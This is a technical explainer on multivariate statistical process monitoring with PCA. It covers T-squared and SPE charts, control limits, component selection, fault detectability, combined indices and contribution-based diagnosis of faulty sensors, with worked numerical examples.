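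A kernel density estimate makes the limit less dependent on individual values. It replaces each value with a small smooth bump, adds up the bumps to get a curve, and sets the limit so that 1% of the area under the curve lies beyond it. *Double-Layer Distributed and Integrated Fault Detection Strategy for Non-Gaussian Dynamic Industrial Systems* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) first tests each variable for normality. It uses principal components and the standard limits for the variables that pass. For the others, it uses a different decomposition, independent component analysis, and sets the limits by kernel density estimation. However, smoothing adds no information about the tail beyond what is in the reference set, so a low false alarm rate still requires many samples.

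The kept directions partly fit the noise in the reference set, so the reference samples have shorter residuals than new normal samples do. Any limit based on the reference residuals is therefore too low, though only slightly when there are many samples and few kept directions. Nomikos and MacGregor report that SPE exceeded its 5% limit on about 5% of points and its 1% limit on 1.2% to 1.5%, but they counted these on the 36 reference batches, which is a lenient test. They give results for only one new batch with acceptable product, and it raised no alarm.

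In *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions and Sensitivity*, Tamura and Tsujita fitted models to data sets of 500 samples each from the Tennessee Eastman simulation, then tested them on 10,000 new normal samples. Several models that kept many directions gave false alarms on about 40% of the new samples, although the limits were meant to give 5%. The limits had to be two to three times higher to bring the rate below 5%. This is a good reason to check limits on normal data that was not used to fit the model.

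Running two charts also raises the overall false alarm rate. If each chart has a rate of 1%, about 2% of normal samples set off at least one, because the scores in the two subspaces are independent for normal data. Setting each chart's rate to about 0.5% keeps the overall rate at 1%. In the two-variable example, this raises the limits to 7.88 for T-squared and 0.473 for SPE.

### Why SPE does not scale the residuals

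T-squared divides each squared score by its variance, but SPE does not. Mu and Venkatasubramanian attribute this to a general assumption that the variance is the same in every residual direction. This would be true if the residuals were only measurement noise of equal size on every sensor, and dividing by the variance would then only change the units. But residual variances are often unequal, and SPE then mainly reflects the residual directions with the largest variance.

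The scaled alternative divides each squared residual score by its eigenvalue and sums the results. It goes back to Hawkins's *The Detection of Errors in Multivariate Data Using Principal Components* (1974). The sum equals the full T-squared minus the retained T-squared. When the covariance is known, the limit for this sum comes from the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each discarded direction.

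Scaling makes no difference when there is only one residual direction. The lot at (2, 2) has an SPE of 8 and a scaled value of 133.3, and each is about 20 times its limit. In their monitor for a Japanese wastewater plant, Yamanaka and colleagues compute a separate SPE for every pair of variables. Each pair has one residual direction, with a variance of 1 minus the size of the correlation. They still divide each SPE by this variance so that they can add the results from strongly and weakly correlated pairs on the same scale.

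When there is more than one residual direction, scaling each by its variance can reveal faults that SPE misses. Suppose the discarded eigenvalues are 0.2 and 0.002, so the 1% limit for SPE is about 1.33. A fault that moves the process by 0.3 along the second direction is 6.7 standard deviations from normal, but it adds only 0.09 to SPE. The same fault adds 45 to the scaled statistic, which has a limit of 9.21. The second direction might represent the difference between the readings of two thermometers on the same pipe, and the fault might be one of them starting to drift.

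Scaling is risky because the estimated variance may be wrong. If the true variance along the second direction is 0.01 rather than 0.002, about one normal sample in five exceeds the scaled limit, while the false alarm rate of SPE stays close to 1%. Such errors are common with small reference sets, because the smallest estimated eigenvalues tend to be too low. Suppose 40 sensors are independent and each has a variance of 1, so every true eigenvalue is 1. With 50 reference samples, the estimated eigenvalues will range from about 0.01 to 3.6 by chance alone, and scaling would make deviations in the direction with the smallest estimate count a hundred times too much.

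Scaling is impossible when the reference set has no variance in some directions. The 36 batches that Nomikos and MacGregor used have 1,000 variables each, but after the mean is subtracted they vary in at most 35 directions. The variance in the other 965 is zero, so scaling would require dividing by zero. SPE still works because it adds up the new batch's squared deviations in those directions without dividing by the variance. Scaling is a reasonable choice when the reference set has many times more samples than variables and the small eigenvalues correspond to relationships that engineers recognise. For most plants with hundreds of sensors, unscaled SPE is safer, although it will miss some small faults.

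### How many directions to keep

The most common rule for choosing *A* is to keep enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variance. Swiercz and Mroczkowska (2020), in *Multiway PCA for Early Leak Detection in a Pipeline System*, a study of leaks in a power plant's steam boiler, give the usual threshold as 85%, or anywhere from 80% to 90%. They also describe the scree graph, which plots the eigenvalues in decreasing order. The analyst keeps the directions before the point where the curve stops falling steeply. Both rules are quick but depend on judgement. A high threshold can also include noise in the principal subspace when there are many noisy sensors.

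Other rules keep a direction only if it explains more variance than expected by chance. The broken-stick rule compares the directions with the pieces of a stick broken at random into as many pieces as there are possible directions. It keeps a direction if its share of the variance exceeds the expected length of the piece with the same rank, as a share of the stick. In Nomikos and MacGregor's data, the first direction explained 38.6% of the variance, while the longest of 36 pieces would average 11.6% of the stick. The second direction explained 11.7%, against 8.8% for the second-longest piece, but the third explained only 6.5%, against 7.4%, so this rule keeps two directions.

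Parallel analysis makes a similar comparison with simulated data. The analyst generates many random data sets with the same numbers of samples and variables as the reference set but no correlations, and finds the eigenvalues of each. The analyst then keeps a direction in the real data only if its eigenvalue is higher than the random data would usually give for the same rank. This guards against keeping directions whose eigenvalues are large only by chance, as can happen in small samples. With the 40 independent sensors described above, parallel analysis would usually keep no directions, while a rule that kept every eigenvalue greater than 1 would keep more than a dozen meaningless ones.

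Cross-validation tests how well the model reproduces samples it was not fitted to. Nomikos and MacGregor left out each batch in turn, fitted the model to the others, and measured the squared error for the omitted batch. The total error cannot increase when the model keeps another direction, because the extra direction can only bring the modelled part closer to the sample. Analysts therefore check whether the error falls by enough to justify the extra direction, rather than looking for the lowest total. One such test supported three directions and another supported either two or three. Nomikos and MacGregor chose three, which explained 57% of the variance. A rule requiring 85% would have kept at least ten, since the fourth direction added 4.6% and later ones add no more than that.

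Tamura and Tsujita found an even wider spread in the number of directions kept for the 16 Tennessee Eastman sensors. Cross-validation kept two, the scree graph kept three, a minimum-eigenvalue rule kept five, and a rule requiring 80% of the variance kept eight. These rules are meant to find the true number of underlying influences on the plant or the best summary of normal data. They don't depend on which faults the monitor has to detect.

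The number of directions kept can change which chart gives the alarm. Suppose three scaled variables have eigenvalues of 2, 0.8 and 0.2, and a fault moves the process by 3 units along the second direction. If engineers keep one direction, T-squared is 0 and SPE is 9, which is above its limit of about 5.4. If they keep two, SPE is 0 and T-squared is 9/0.8, or 11.25, which is above its limit of 9.21. An operator who reads an SPE alarm as a broken relationship between variables, and a T-squared alarm as an unusually large normal movement, would describe the same fault differently in the two cases.

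The choice can also affect whether there is an alarm. If the fault moves the process by only 2.5 units, SPE is 6.25 with one direction kept, still above the limit. With two kept, T-squared is 7.8 and neither chart raises an alarm.

Tamura and Tsujita saw this effect in their simulations. Removing noisy directions from the residual subspace lowers the SPE limit, so SPE becomes more sensitive to a fault as *A* rises. Once the model includes a direction close to that of the fault, SPE loses sensitivity and T-squared gains it. When the stripper's pressure sensor became noisy, SPE was most sensitive with 13 directions and T-squared with 14. For random changes in the temperature of one feed, the best numbers were 14 and 15. For an offset in a flow sensor, they calculated that 4 directions were best for SPE and 8 for T-squared. They also cite an earlier study by Himes and colleagues, which used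 51 sensors from the same simulation. In that study, SPE detected one fault soonest with 28 to 30 directions, while T-squared needed at least 34.

They therefore suggest choosing *A* by the ratio of each statistic to its limit during a fault. If one setting must serve for several faults, they use two models that differ by one direction. They calculated SPE from a model with 11 directions and T-squared from one with 12, so the twelfth direction contributed to both statistics. They acknowledge that this method requires examples of the faults. One of the main attractions of principal component monitoring is that it requires only normal data. For unknown faults, they suggest running models with many values of *A* if there is enough computing power. Engineers would then have more charts and would have to raise the limits to keep the overall false alarm rate the same. Large values of *A* also caused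 the 40% false alarm rate, so the gain in sensitivity is real only if the limits are right.

### Scaling the variables

Changing the units of a measurement does not affect full T-squared, but it can change how principal component analysis divides the directions between the two charts. Suppose a temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, and a pressure that varies independently has a standard deviation of 50 kilopascals, or 0.5 bar. If engineers keep one direction without scaling the data, they keep the pressure when it is in kilopascals, because its variance is 2,500 and the temperature's is only 4. In bar, the pressure's variance is 0.25, so they keep the temperature.

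Suppose the temperature is 8 °C too high while the pressure is average. With the pressure in kilopascals, SPE is 64, above its limit of 26.5, and T-squared is 0. With the pressure in bar, T-squared is 16, above its limit of 6.63, and SPE is 0.

Dividing each variable by its standard deviation removes this dependence on units, but it is still a choice about how much each variable matters. It gives a sensor that records almost only noise the same weight as one that follows the whole process. For measurements of product quality, MacGregor and Kourti prefer to weight each variable according to its specification limits or some other measure of its importance. A deviation then counts as large if it matters to the customer, even if the variable often deviates that much.

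Nomikos and MacGregor point out that engineers can give more weight to an important variable or part of a batch. Sampling more often during part of a batch also gives that part more weight, because it adds columns to the data for that period. Two engineers with the same records can therefore build different monitors without either making a mistake. They need to record the scaling with the model, because the scores, residuals and limits all depend on it.

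### Partial least squares

Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not they affect the product. When quality measurements are available, engineers can use partial least squares to find directions in the process data that help predict quality. In the most common version, described by MacGregor and Kourti, each row of *X* holds the process measurements for one sample and the same row of *Y* holds its quality measurements, with both matrices centred and scaled. The first direction is the eigenvector of *X*ᵀ*YY*ᵀ*X* with the largest eigenvalue. Scores along it have the greatest covariance with quality, so the process data must vary a lot along this direction and in a way that is related to the product. The method then subtracts from *X* what this direction explains and repeats the calculation to find the next one.

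As before, the T-squared chart uses the kept scores and the SPE chart uses the residuals of the process measurements. MacGregor and Kourti applied this method to the simulated polyethylene reactor described earlier, this time using the temperatures, pressures and flows along the reactor as well as the hourly quality measurements. Three directions explained 90% of the variation in quality and productivity. When fouling began, both charts quickly gave an alarm, before the laboratory results were available.

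This version needs a reference set in which every process sample has a matching quality measurement, and quality measurements are often the scarcest data in a plant. It also leaves large normal variations in the residual subspace if they are only weakly related to the measured qualities. Those variations raise the SPE limit, which may make SPE less sensitive to other faults.

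## Which faults raise each statistic and which raise neither

A sample can trigger an alarm on the T-squared chart, the SPE chart, both, or neither. Engineers use the result as a first clue to what has happened, before they look at individual variables.

### The four results

Suppose a pump sends liquid through a heater and into a tank. Flow meters measure the flow at each end of the pipe, and other sensors record the pump's power and the heater's steam supply. If operators raise the throughput beyond the range in the reference set, both flows, the power and the steam supply rise in roughly their usual proportions. The sample is far from the mean but still close to the principal subspace, so only T-squared raises an alarm. If one flow meter becomes biased instead, its reading no longer agrees with the other meter or with the pump's power. This raises SPE, but a moderate bias in one sensor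 has little effect on the scores.

A leak between the two meters also makes them disagree. If a controller then speeds up the pump to keep the flow into the tank steady, the upstream flow and the power may rise far enough for T-squared to exceed its limit too. A new side reaction in a reactor can also raise both statistics, because it releases heat that the feed rate does not account for and may push temperatures far from their means. The fouling in MacGregor and Kourti's simulated polyethylene reactor exceeded the limits on both charts.

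| Charts with an alarm | A fault that could cause it | A harmless change that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A contaminant that affects no sensor | Ordinary variation |
| T-squared only | A feed valve that sticks open and raises every flow downstream | A planned increase in throughput |
| SPE only | A biased flow meter | A newly recalibrated flow meter |
| Both | A leak, with a controller making up the lost flow | A switch to a new product |

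The same fault can raise different statistics as it grows. In the two-variable example, suppose one sensor is faulty and the other reads exactly its mean. SPE exceeds its limit when the faulty reading is 0.89 standard deviations from its mean, and T-squared exceeds its limit at 5.07. A slightly biased sensor therefore raises only SPE, but a sensor that fails completely and reads zero may raise both.

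### Extreme operation or new behaviour

A common rule is that a T-squared alarm means the process is in an extreme version of its normal state, while an SPE alarm means something new has happened. Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026) describe the two statistics in much this way in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*. Liu and Liu (2019), in *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC*, argue that engineers should usually expect SPE, not T-squared, to detect a fault.

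The rule works well if the reference set includes every usual kind of variation, the relationships between the variables are close to linear, and the model keeps a suitable number of directions. The number of directions matters because, as the previous section showed, the same movement can raise SPE in a model that keeps one direction and T-squared in a model that keeps two.

Curved relationships can also make an extreme but harmless state look new. The pressure drop along a pipe rises roughly with the square of the flow. If the flow normally has a standard deviation of 5% of its mean, the pressure drop has one of about 10%, and a straight line fits the relationship well. If operators then raise the flow by 30%, or six standard deviations, the line predicts a 60% rise in the pressure drop. The actual rise is 69%, which is 0.9 standard deviations above the prediction. If flow and pressure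 drop have a correlation of 0.99 in normal operation, SPE is about six times its limit, although the pipe has no fault.

Whether a fault raises SPE depends on the reference set. MacGregor and Kourti had records of 25 batches from an industrial polymer reactor, two of which had produced polymer with unusual properties. They first fitted a model to all 25 batches, so the two bad ones helped to define the principal subspace. The scores of these two stood apart from the main cluster, each along a different direction. They then fitted a model to only the 23 good batches and monitored one of the bad batches as if it were arriving in real time. Almost all of its points were above the 95% limit for SPE, and T-squared exceeded its limit after 15 time intervals.

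T-squared can also detect new behaviour, because it rises when readings are jointly unusual within the principal subspace. Suppose there are 16 sensors, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The first eigenvector gives each sensor a weight of 1/4 and has an eigenvalue of 1 + 15 × 0.5, or 8.5. The other 15 eigenvalues are all 0.5. If every sensor reads 2.5 standard deviations above its mean, each reading is within its single-variable chart's limit of 2.58. But the first score is 16 × 2.5 × 1/4, or 10. With only this direction kept, T-squared is 100/8.5, or 11.8, well above its limit of 6.63. SPE is 0 because the sample lies exactly along the first direction.

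No sensor has an extreme reading in this example, but moderately correlated sensors are rarely all so high at once. Fewer than one normal sample in a thousand has an average this far from zero. T-squared would exceed its limit even if all 16 sensors were only 1.9 standard deviations above their means. MacGregor and Kourti recommend this kind of averaging for events that are hard to see in any one variable. The cause might be a fault in electronics that all the sensors share, or an unusually hot day.

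When two or more directions are kept, a new combination of scores can push T-squared over its limit even if each score is within its own. Suppose throughput drives one score and feed composition drives the other, and both scores are 2.5 standard deviations from their means. Each is within its limit of 2.58, but T-squared is 12.5, above the limit of 9.21 for two directions.

An alarm on either chart therefore shows where the sample lies relative to the model, but not whether the cause is harmful. To decide that, engineers need to know which variables are responsible and what was happening in the plant at the time.

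### How large a fault must be

Dunia and Qin (1998), in *Subspace Approach to Multidimensional Fault Identification and Reconstruction*, worked out when a fault is detectable from its direction and size. In the simplest case, the scaled sample is

*z* = *z*\* + *f*ξ

where *z*\* is the sample that the sensors would have recorded without the fault, ξ is a direction of length 1, and *f* is the size of the fault. For a bias in the first of two sensors, ξ is (1, 0). A leak that changes a flow and a pressure has an entry for each. *A unified geometric approach to process and sensor fault identification* (1998), a companion paper, uses such a direction for both sensor faults and process faults. If a fault moves several variables in proportions that change from case to case, one direction is not enough, so Dunia and Qin describe it by a subspace.

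Consider a fault of magnitude *f* in direction ξ. Let *r* be the part of ξ in the residual subspace and *e*\* the residual of the sample without the fault. The fault changes the residual from *e*\* to *e*\* + *fr*. If *r* is zero, the fault lies entirely in the principal subspace and does not affect SPE, however large it is, so SPE cannot detect it.

To find a sufficient condition, suppose that the sample would have passed the SPE chart without the fault, so *e*\* is no longer than δ. In the worst case, *e*\* has length δ and points directly against *fr*, so it cancels as much of the fault as possible. The length of the new residual is then |*f*| × ‖*r*‖ - δ, where ‖*r*‖ is the length of *r*. This is greater than δ if

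|*f*| × ‖*r*‖ > 2δ

In the two-variable example, a bias in one sensor has an *r* of (0.5, 0.5), with a length of 0.707. The SPE limit is 0.398, so δ is 0.631. If the sample would otherwise have been within the SPE limit, SPE is certain to raise an alarm when the bias is greater than 2 × 0.631/0.707, or about 1.79 standard deviations. The sensor's own chart is certain to raise an alarm only when the bias is greater than 5.15 standard deviations, because the true value could be at one limit and the bias would have to move the reading past the other.

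Smaller faults often raise an alarm too, because the worst case is rare. A bias of one standard deviation sets off the SPE chart on about 62% of samples and the single-variable chart on about 6%.

This advantage depends on the strong correlation of -0.94. With the 16 sensors, SPE includes noise from 15 residual directions, and its 1% limit is 15.3. A bias in one sensor must exceed 8.1 standard deviations before SPE is certain to detect it, so the single-variable chart guarantees detection at a smaller bias. With a bias of three standard deviations, SPE exceeds its limit on about half of samples, while the faulty sensor's own chart raises an alarm on 66%. But 16 such charts would give many more false alarms, and widening their limits to bring the overall false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the 66% to about a third. Engineers who especially want to catch a large error in one sensor have good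 reason to keep a few single-variable alarms alongside the two statistics.

In *Generalization and analysis of sufficient conditions for PCA-based fault detectability and isolability*, Mnassri, El Adel and Ouladsine extend the condition to any statistic with a quadratic form, including T-squared. The same worst-case argument applies, with distances scaled by the eigenvalues. In the two-variable example, T-squared is certain to detect a bias in one sensor only if the bias exceeds 10.1 standard deviations. Only T-squared can detect a fault along the falling diagonal, and detection is certain only when the fault moves each variable by more than about 5.1 standard deviations.

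### One false alarm rate for two charts

Engineers can get an overall false alarm rate of α from two independent charts by setting each chart's rate to 1 - √(1 - α), the Šidák correction. For an overall rate of 1%, each chart's rate is 0.501%. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of charts, giving 0.5% here, and keeps the overall rate at or below α even if the charts are not independent.

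Bonacina, Zago and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Process Monitoring of Isolated and Persistent Defects in Complex Geometrical Shapes*, used both corrections. They compared scans of 13 egg-shaped lattices from a 3D printer with the design. One pair of T-squared and SPE charts monitored excess material, and another pair monitored missing material. The two pairs could be correlated, so they used Bonferroni to divide an overall false-alarm rate of 5% into 2.5% for each pair. They assumed that T-squared and SPE were independent within a pair and used Šidák to give each chart a rate of about 1.26%.

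The charts can have unequal shares of the overall rate. If operators often change the throughput for good reasons, engineers could give T-squared a rate of 0.2% and SPE a rate of 0.8%. Compared with equal shares, this raises the T-squared limit in the two-variable example from 7.88 to 9.55 and lowers the SPE limit from 0.473 to 0.422. The monitor becomes more sensitive to broken relationships and less sensitive to large normal movements, while the overall rate stays at 1%.

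These calculations assume that each chart has its intended false alarm rate. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which an AI agent responds to faults in a chemical process, sets the limit for each statistic at either the theoretical 99% limit or the value that 1% of the 3,040 training samples exceed, whichever is larger. This protects against a theoretical limit that is too low because the data are not normally distributed, but it makes the charts less sensitive whenever the theoretical limit is the larger one.

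### Combining the statistics

Engineers who want a single chart can combine the two statistics. Yue and Qin (2001), in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*, divide each statistic by its limit and add the results:

φ = SPE/δ² + T²/τ²

where τ² is the T-squared limit. The limit for φ can come from Box's approximation and usually lies between 1 and 2. In three models that Liu and Liu fitted to a building's cooling system, it ranged from 1.36 to 1.41.

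In the two-variable example, φ equals full T-squared divided by 6.63, and its 1% limit is 1.39. The region that passes is therefore the tilted ellipse from the first section rather than the tilted rectangle of two separate charts. A lot at (2.5, -1.7) has a T-squared of 4.55 and an SPE of 0.32, so it passes both charts. But it is fairly close to both limits, and its φ of 1.49 is high enough to raise an alarm. A lot at (2.9, -2.9) has a T-squared of 8.67, which exceeds the limit of 7.88 that applies when two charts share a 1% false-alarm rate, but its φ of 1.31 is within the limit.

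The combined index is slightly worse at detecting a biased sensor in this example because it includes a direction that the bias barely affects. It is certain to raise an alarm only for a bias above 2.07 standard deviations, compared with 1.95 for SPE when the two charts share the 1% rate.

How engineers weight the two statistics can matter more than whether they combine them. *Unsupervised High Impedance Fault Detection Using Autoencoder and Principal Component Analysis* (2023), a study of faults in electrical networks, sets its combined limit from a chi-square distribution with *l* + *h* degrees of freedom, where *l* is the number of directions kept and *h* is the effective number of residual directions. This limit suits an index that adds T-squared to SPE/*g*, where *g* is the multiplier in Box's approximation. In the 16-sensor example, this index equals full T-squared. When every sensor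 is at 2.5, the index is 11.8, below the limit of 32.0, so it raises no alarm. Yue and Qin's index is 1.77 for the same sample, above its limit of about 1.46. Their index gives the one kept direction almost five times the weight of each residual direction.

A combined index also makes an alarm harder to interpret. A φ of 2 could come from a planned increase in throughput or from a flow meter whose readings don't fit the related measurements. Liu and Liu adopted the index because T-squared and SPE sometimes gave inconsistent results, but that inconsistency can help distinguish such causes. A sensible compromise is to use φ to raise the alarm and then look at T-squared and SPE separately.

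### Faults that neither chart detects

Small faults can be hard to distinguish from normal variation. In the study of 3D-printed lattices, a T-squared chart flagged the ninth lattice, which had a strut missing. Neither of the charts for excess material flagged the last four lattices, which had small amounts of extra plastic around the struts. Bonacina and colleagues explain that these charts are poor at detecting small persistent changes because each point uses only one sample. Charts that combine evidence from several samples detect such changes better. The researchers also included the last four lattices among the 13 they used to fit the model, which probably made the defects look more like normal variation.

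A broad reference set can also hide small faults, because more variation counts as normal. Liu and Liu added a bias of about 1 °C to one temperature sensor in records from a cooling system in Singapore. A single model of three operating conditions, using the combined index, raised an alarm on 7.36% of the 1,032 faulty samples, while separate models for each condition raised an alarm on 98%. The higher rate is evidence of better detection only if the separate models rarely raise alarms on normal samples from the same days.

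Feedback control can hide much larger faults. Suppose a controller holds a reactor's temperature steady by adjusting a cooling valve, and deposits build up on the cooling surface. The controller opens the valve further, so the temperature stays normal. If the monitor records the temperature but not the valve position, its data may look normal. Even if it records the valve position, the extra opening may be within the usual range. The extra opening stands out only when the monitor also includes what normally determines the valve position, such as the feed rate and cooling water temperature. The valve is then too far open for those conditions, which raises SPE as a biased sensor would.

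For this reason, *OperAItor* includes controller outputs as well as 34 process measurements among its 42 monitored features. But in its initial protocol, the agent acts only when the principal component monitor confirms a problem, so a conventional alarm or a controller at its limit does not trigger a decision by itself. This is risky because a controller at its limit can be the clearest sign of a fault it has been masking.

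Lippi and colleagues tested two disturbances with feedback control in the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The first was a severe fault, the loss of one of the plant's feeds. When they made small changes to a setpoint, the responses of the reactor pressure and the cooling valve still stayed within their normal 95% bands. SPE rose, but T-squared overlapped with its values in normal operation. The second disturbance was a sudden change in the temperature of the cooling water. The controller compensated by moving the cooling valve to a new position, and both statistics largely overlapped with their values in normal operation. Lippi and colleagues consider this disturbance harmless, although it may leave the valve with less room to respond to the next one. They also averaged each statistic over a whole 10-hour run, which could hide a short alarm at the start.

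A controller can also hide a fault in its own sensor. If a temperature sensor reads 2 °C too high, the controller cools the reactor until the reading returns to the setpoint. The reading then looks normal, but the reactor is 2 °C too cold. Only other measurements, such as a second thermometer or the cooling flow, can reveal the fault.

No choice of statistic or limit will detect a fault that does not affect any measured variable. In Dunia and Qin's model, the displacement *f*ξ is then zero. MacGregor and Kourti give the example of a polymer whose manufacturer measures only how it flows. Changes in its chemical structure could affect how it performs for the customer without affecting those measurements, though they might show up in the temperatures and pressures of the process that made it. Engineers can test for this problem if they have records of past faults, but the test does not cover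 kinds of fault that have never occurred. MacGregor and Kourti ran such a test by fitting their first model to all 25 polymer batches, to find out whether the process data could distinguish the two bad ones.

Finally, an abnormal sample can lie in the principal subspace close to the mean, where both statistics are near zero. This can happen when a data link fails and keeps repeating the last set of good readings. Each repeated sample passes both charts because neither statistic measures change between samples. A single frozen sensor is easier to detect because SPE rises once the other variables move away from the values that match its reading.

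The mean of the reference set can be an abnormal state if the set covers several ways of operating. MacGregor and Kourti describe 350 hours of data from a mineral processing plant, in which the scores for one unit formed three separate clusters, each for a different set of operating conditions. The mean of such clusters can fall in a gap where the plant rarely operates. A plant stuck halfway between two product grades could therefore have a lower T-squared than when making either grade correctly.

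## Finding the variables responsible for an alarm

An SPE of 6 could come from one sensor with a residual of 2.45 or from 24 sensors with residuals of 0.5 each. An engineer would inspect the sensor in the first case and look for a shared cause in the second. After an alarm, engineers therefore go back to the individual variables. This step meets Jackson's fourth condition, which is to help identify the problem.

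### Contribution plots

A contribution is the part of a statistic that engineers assign to one variable, and a contribution plot is a bar chart of these contributions. Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, credit the formula for SPE contributions to a 1993 conference paper by Miller, Swanson and Heckler. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, credit MacGregor and colleagues with introducing the plots to process monitoring, and say the plots are by far the most popular way to trace an alarm because they are easy to compute and require no records of past faults.

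SPE is already a sum with one term for each variable, so the contribution of variable *i* is its squared residual, *e*ᵢ².

Retained T-squared is a sum over scores, and each score mixes all the variables. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (2009) describes a diagnosis in two steps. Engineers first find the scores that are large relative to their standard deviations, and then find the variables that contribute most to those scores. Variable *i* adds *p*ᵢₐ*z*ᵢ to score *a*, where *z*ᵢ is its scaled reading and *p*ᵢₐ is its loading, meaning its entry in eigenvector *a*. Multiplying this share by *t*ₐ/λₐ and adding up over the kept directions gives one contribution for each variable:

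contribution of variable *i* to T² = *z*ᵢ (*p*ᵢ₁*t*₁/λ₁ + ... + *p*ᵢ_A*t*_A/λ_A)

In the earlier example of 16 sensors that all read 2.5, each sensor contributes 0.74 to the T-squared of 11.8. The plot has 16 equal bars, which suggests a cause that all the sensors share.

### Smearing

Contributions can be large even for variables without a fault. Suppose three thermometers measure the temperature of one pipe. The principal direction weights them equally, so the modelled part of each reading is the average of all three. If the true temperature is at its mean and the first thermometer has a bias of *f*, the average is *f*/3 and the residuals are 2*f*/3, -*f*/3 and -*f*/3. For a bias of 3, the contributions to SPE are 4, 1 and 1, so the two unbiased thermometers account for a third of the total.

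Van den Kerkhof and colleagues call this smearing and credit Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000) with first reporting it. Smearing happens because the model compresses all the readings into a few scores and then reconstructs the readings from them, which spreads an error in one sensor over the others. The spread is usually greatest between variables that are strongly correlated in the reference set, because they have similar loadings. It also depends on how many directions the model keeps.

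With three thermometers, the faulty one still contributes the most to SPE. With only two, if the first reads 3 too high, the residuals are 1.5 and -1.5, and the contributions are equal. The residuals would be the same if the second thermometer read 3 too low, so SPE cannot identify the faulty one.

Alcala and Qin prove that a healthy variable can even have the largest contribution, however large the fault is. For example, suppose a pipe splits into two branches, with a flow meter on the main pipe and one on each branch, and the branch flows have standard deviations 60% and 45% as large as that of the total. The total equals the sum of the branches, so there is one residual direction, which is (0.8, -0.48, -0.36) in scaled units. If the meter on the smaller branch has a bias of five standard deviations, SPE is 3.24. The healthy meter on the main pipe contributes 64% of this, the healthy meter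 on the larger branch 23%, and the faulty meter only 13%. These shares would be the same if either of the other meters were faulty instead, or if none were.

One way to handle such uneven contributions is to give each variable its own limit. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) sets these limits from the distribution of each contribution under normal operating conditions, and flags a component of the model only when its contribution exceeds its limit. This avoids blaming a variable merely because it always contributes a lot, but it does not remove smearing. In the flow-meter example, each contribution is a fixed share of SPE, so all three exceed their limits at the same time.

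The contributions also depend on the choice of formula, because a statistic can be divided among variables in more than one way. For T-squared, Alcala and Qin use a formula from Wise and colleagues that gives no negative contributions. It divides each score by its standard deviation, converts the results back into variables and squares them. If the three thermometers read 3, 0 and 0, this formula assigns a third of T-squared to each, while the formula given earlier assigns all of it to the first. An alternative formula for SPE multiplies each residual by the reading, which gives 6, 0 and 0 for the same readings. It smears less, but it can produce negative contributions, which are hard to interpret. For readings of 4, 1 and 1, it gives 8, -1 and -1.

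### Reconstruction-based contributions

Alcala and Qin propose a different calculation, which builds on Dunia and Qin's work on fault directions. They replace each variable's reading in turn with the value that minimizes the statistic. The resulting drop in the statistic is that variable's reconstruction-based contribution.

If the three thermometers read 3, 0 and 0, SPE is 6. Changing the first reading to 0 reduces SPE to zero, so the first thermometer's contribution is 6. The best value for the second is 1.5, halfway between the other two. This leaves an SPE of 4.5, so its contribution is only 1.5, and the same is true of the third. For SPE there is a short formula,

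contribution of variable *i* = *e*ᵢ²/*c*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is the fraction of a bias in sensor *i* that remains in that sensor's own residual. It is 2/3 for each of the three thermometers.

When one sensor has a fault so large that the normal variation in the sample is negligible, no other variable can have a larger reconstruction-based contribution, because correcting the faulty sensor reduces the statistic to zero. Other variables can tie with it, however. In the flow-meter example, changing any one of the three readings can make the flows balance again, so all three contributions equal the full SPE of 3.24. For the same fault, a second meter on the main pipe would narrow the search to the two branch meters. Correcting either main-pipe meter would remove only 32% of SPE, but the branch meters would still be tied.

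T-squared has the same problem when the model keeps only one direction. Changing any single variable can bring the score to zero, so every variable has the same contribution. Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017) prove this in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* and conclude that the method has no diagnostic ability in that case.

Reconstruction-based contributions are still subject to smearing, in which one fault also raises the contributions of healthy variables. Alcala and Qin derived a control limit for each contribution but concluded that, because of smearing, the limits could not identify the faulty variable. They recommend using the size of the contributions instead.

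When several sensors fail at once, the largest contribution may not belong to a faulty one. Suppose two of the three thermometers have a bias of 3, so the readings are 3, 3 and 0. The average is 2, the residuals are 1, 1 and -2, and the reconstruction-based contributions are 1.5, 1.5 and 6. The method wrongly identifies the healthy thermometer as faulty because the other two have the same bias. But the readings would be identical if the temperature had risen by 3 and the third thermometer had stuck at its old value, and the method would then be right. The engineer needs other information, such as a maintenance record, to tell which happened.

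### The Mason-Tracy-Young decomposition

Another approach, which Mason, Tracy and Young proposed in 1995, divides full T-squared into independent terms. Engineers first put the variables in some order. The first term, called unconditional, is the squared deviation of the first variable from its mean, divided by its variance. The other terms are conditional. For the second, engineers use the reference set to predict the second variable from the first, square the gap between the reading and the prediction, and divide by the variance of that gap in normal operation. The third term compares the third variable with a prediction from the first two, and so on. *A Practical Approach for Interpreting Multivariate T-2 Control Chart Signals* (1997) explains this link with regression and uses it to interpret alarms. The terms add up to full T-squared in any order.

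The table shows the decomposition for the earlier pair of quality variables, which have a correlation of -0.94. When the covariance is known, each term exceeds its limit of 6.63 in 1% of normal lots.

| Lot | First variable alone | Second variable, given the first | Full T-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, -4) | 16.0 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4.0 | 129.3 | 133.3 |
| (3, 0) | 9.0 | 68.3 | 77.3 |

A large unconditional term is a sign of marginal novelty, as for the lot at (4, -4), and a large conditional term is a sign of joint novelty, as for the lot at (2, 2). Reversing the order of the variables gives the same terms for (2, 2), so the terms give no reason to blame one variable over the other. For the lot at (3, 0), the reversed order gives 0 for the second variable alone and 77.3 for the first given the second. The first variable is more likely to be responsible because it is both out of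 range and inconsistent with the second.

The last term in any order is also the last variable's reconstruction-based contribution to full T-squared. For the lot at (3, 0), correcting the first variable removes all 77.3. Correcting the second removes 68.3 and leaves 9.0, because the first variable is still three standard deviations from its mean. The two variables would tie on SPE alone, but the contribution to full T-squared differs between them because it also reflects how unusual the corrected sample would be.

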